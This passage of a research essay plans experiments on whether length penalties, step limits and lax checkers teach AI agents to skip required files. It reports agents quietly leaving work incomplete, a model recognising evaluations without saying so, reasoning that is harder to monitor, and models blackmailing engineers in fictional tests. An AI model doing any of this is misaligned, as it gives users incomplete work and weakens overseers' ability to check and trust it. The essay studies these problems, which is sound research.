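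On the training tasks, the effect of a length penalty probably depends on how strict the checker is. A strict checker gives zero to a review that skips a file, so if the penalty takes only part of a correct answer's reward, a complete review still scores higher. A lax checker may accept the incomplete review, and then even a small penalty can make skipping the file score higher. But the agent may also learn a general preference for short runs and carry it to new jobs, whichever checker it was trained with. The experimenter should therefore measure completeness both on jobs like those in training and on unfamiliar ones.

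The interaction could also have the opposite sign. If the checker gives longer reports higher scores, as the reward model used by Zeng and colleagues did, a penalty may remove padding and leave more of the budget for work. The expected sign therefore depends on whether a lax checker fails to detect missing files or rewards length.

The effects of the penalty and the limit could partly overlap, because an agent that has learned to be brief seldom reaches the limit. If so, a tight limit would do less harm when added to a penalty than when used alone.

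Training only four of the eight combinations would halve the cost, but with the usual choice of four, the effect of the step limit can't be distinguished from the interaction between the penalty and the checker.

### How many runs a test needs

The penalised Qwen3-4B model's drop from 94% to 84% on the spelling task is a useful guide to the size of effect worth looking for. An experiment's power is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and 80% power, the number of runs needed in each condition is approximately

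$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.94\times0.06+0.84\times0.16\big]}{(0.94-0.84)^2} = \frac{7.84\times0.1908}{0.01}\approx 150.$$

The spelling experiment had 100 runs per condition, which gives about 63% power if those are the true rates. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 94% versus 91%, takes about 1,200 runs per condition.

An experimenter who looks at ten behaviours should also require stronger evidence for each. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by ten raises the number of runs needed to detect the 10-point difference from 150 to about 250. Naming one main outcome in advance, such as the share of runs in which the agent opens every required file, avoids the need for these extra runs.

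The crossed design would need 1,200 test runs, with 150 per combination. Pooling the two step limits leaves 300 runs for each pairing of penalty and checker, which gives about 80% power to detect a 10-point interaction if the success rates are in the same range.

But these figures treat every run as independent, and runs from one trained copy share whatever happened by chance in its training. Suppose each condition has three copies with 50 runs each, and the runs of one copy have a correlation of only 0.02. The number of independent runs they are worth is

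$$\frac{150}{1+49\times0.02}\approx 76.$$

Even unlimited runs from three copies would give only as much information as 150 independent runs, so the experimenter should train more copies instead of retesting the same ones. Published results often omit this variation between training runs. For example, Dang and colleagues base their margins of error on four evaluations of each trained model, which don't show how much the results would differ after a second training run.

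The jobs need variety too, which the spelling experiment lacked.

### What outsiders can test

Researchers outside the companies can run all the training experiments on open models. They can also learn a good deal about commercial agents by changing what the agent is told and allowed to do. *UltraHorizon* (2025), a benchmark of long exploration tasks, tests models both when they can stop whenever they choose and when they must use a fixed number of steps, because some submitted their results too early and others too late. If an agent finds much more when it has to use all its steps, it was missing results by stopping early.

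Outsiders can also vary the stated budget, for example by telling an agent that it has 100, 300 or 1,000 steps left while the real limit stays at 1,000. If the agent does more complete work when the stated number is higher, it is responding to an expected limit, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to do when Cognition gave it an apparently larger context window. A habit learned only from a length penalty should depend much less on the stated number. More complete work at higher stated budgets would make it more likely that short training episodes taught the agent this response, but wouldn't prove it.

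Only a developer can retrain a commercial model with one reward term changed, or count how many of its training rollouts hit the limit. Developers can also track how a habit develops during training. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tracks signs of misaligned behaviour across the steps of reinforcement learning. Tracking completeness the same way would show whether agents begin to skip files when developers add a penalty or when rollouts start to hit the limit.

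Access doesn't guarantee that a developer will find the cause. When Anthropic began investigating the complaints about Claude Code in March 2026, neither its employees' use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first. It later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time, tested the effects more broadly, and found that the instruction to write less had caused harm. Outsiders can use this method only where they control the instructions.

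Developers can also compare tests with real use. OpenAI found that models that often engage in "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about what an evaluator wants) respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production. An outsider's 80-file test may therefore rank agents correctly but misstate how often they skip work for real users.

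### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

Asking an agent why it stopped isn't a reliable test, because a model doesn't normally have access to its reward formula or training logs. Its training data probably includes many complaints and theories about "lazy" models, and it can produce a plausible answer from those. In the audit of Claude Code, for instance, Claude Opus 4.6 gave reduced thinking as the cause, although the logs weren't enough to establish that.

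An agent's answer about what it did is more useful than its answer about why, because researchers can check the first against the log. For example, the log shows whether the agent opened the last file, but not whether a length penalty taught it to skip that file.

Reasoning written during the run is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, but it can leave out the choice that matters, as Qwen3-4B's did when it dropped methods from a class. This problem may be worse in newer models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team has become more concerned about methods that rely on a model's outputs and written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

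Researchers can look at a model's internal activity instead. For *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model had sometimes recognised an evaluation without saying so. The team released trained versions for popular open models, so other researchers could look for signs that an agent registers the unopened files when it stops.

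This evidence is still indirect. The training rewards a description for allowing an accurate reconstruction, not directly for being true. Even a true description would show only what the model represented at that moment, not which part of training made it stop.

### Whether habits from mathematics carry over to agents

Most experiments on length penalties trained models on mathematics, so their relevance to agents depends on how far the trained habits spread to other tasks. Those habits may not spread far, since Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

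Two other results, both from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, point the same way. Extra training on documents about misaligned AI, done before reasoning training, made a model less aligned in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the reasoning training. In more realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents had been about aligned or misaligned AI. OpenAI calls these early negative results, and they concern one model.

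The other result comes from attempts to stop models from blackmailing engineers in fictional scenarios. According to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june*, training on scenarios similar to the test suppressed blackmail in the test but didn't reduce misalignment in separate audits. A penalty experiment could fail in the same way. If an experimenter trains an agent to open every file in 80-file reviews, a perfect score on similar reviews wouldn't show that the agent now runs its tests or reads code before editing it.

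Some training does carry over to tasks that look quite different from the ones trained on. *Teaching Claude Why*, a study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, found that training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the model's own misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas to about zero. Superficial similarity between tasks is therefore a poor guide to what will carry over.

Brevity may also carry over to new tasks more easily than good conduct. A model faces ethical dilemmas only occasionally, but it has to choose a method and decide when to stop in every answer, and a length penalty affects both choices. This would explain why models trained to be brief in mathematics usually became briefer in other subjects. It is a guess, though, and a model that gives shorter answers to science questions won't necessarily leave files unopened when it works as an agent.

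A direct test would be to train copies of a model on mathematics alone, with and without a penalty, then measure completeness on tasks that are less and less like mathematics: checking a text for spelling mistakes, rewriting one large class, and reviewing 80 files with tools. If the penalty lowers completeness on the first two but not on the third, we can infer little about agents from the mathematics results.

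The copies should then go through ordinary agent training, with no penalty and a strict checker, and repeat the same tests. Commercial agents get a lot of training after they learn mathematics, and that later training could erase the habit, as reasoning training erased the effects of OpenAI's documents. With a lax checker, it might preserve the habit.
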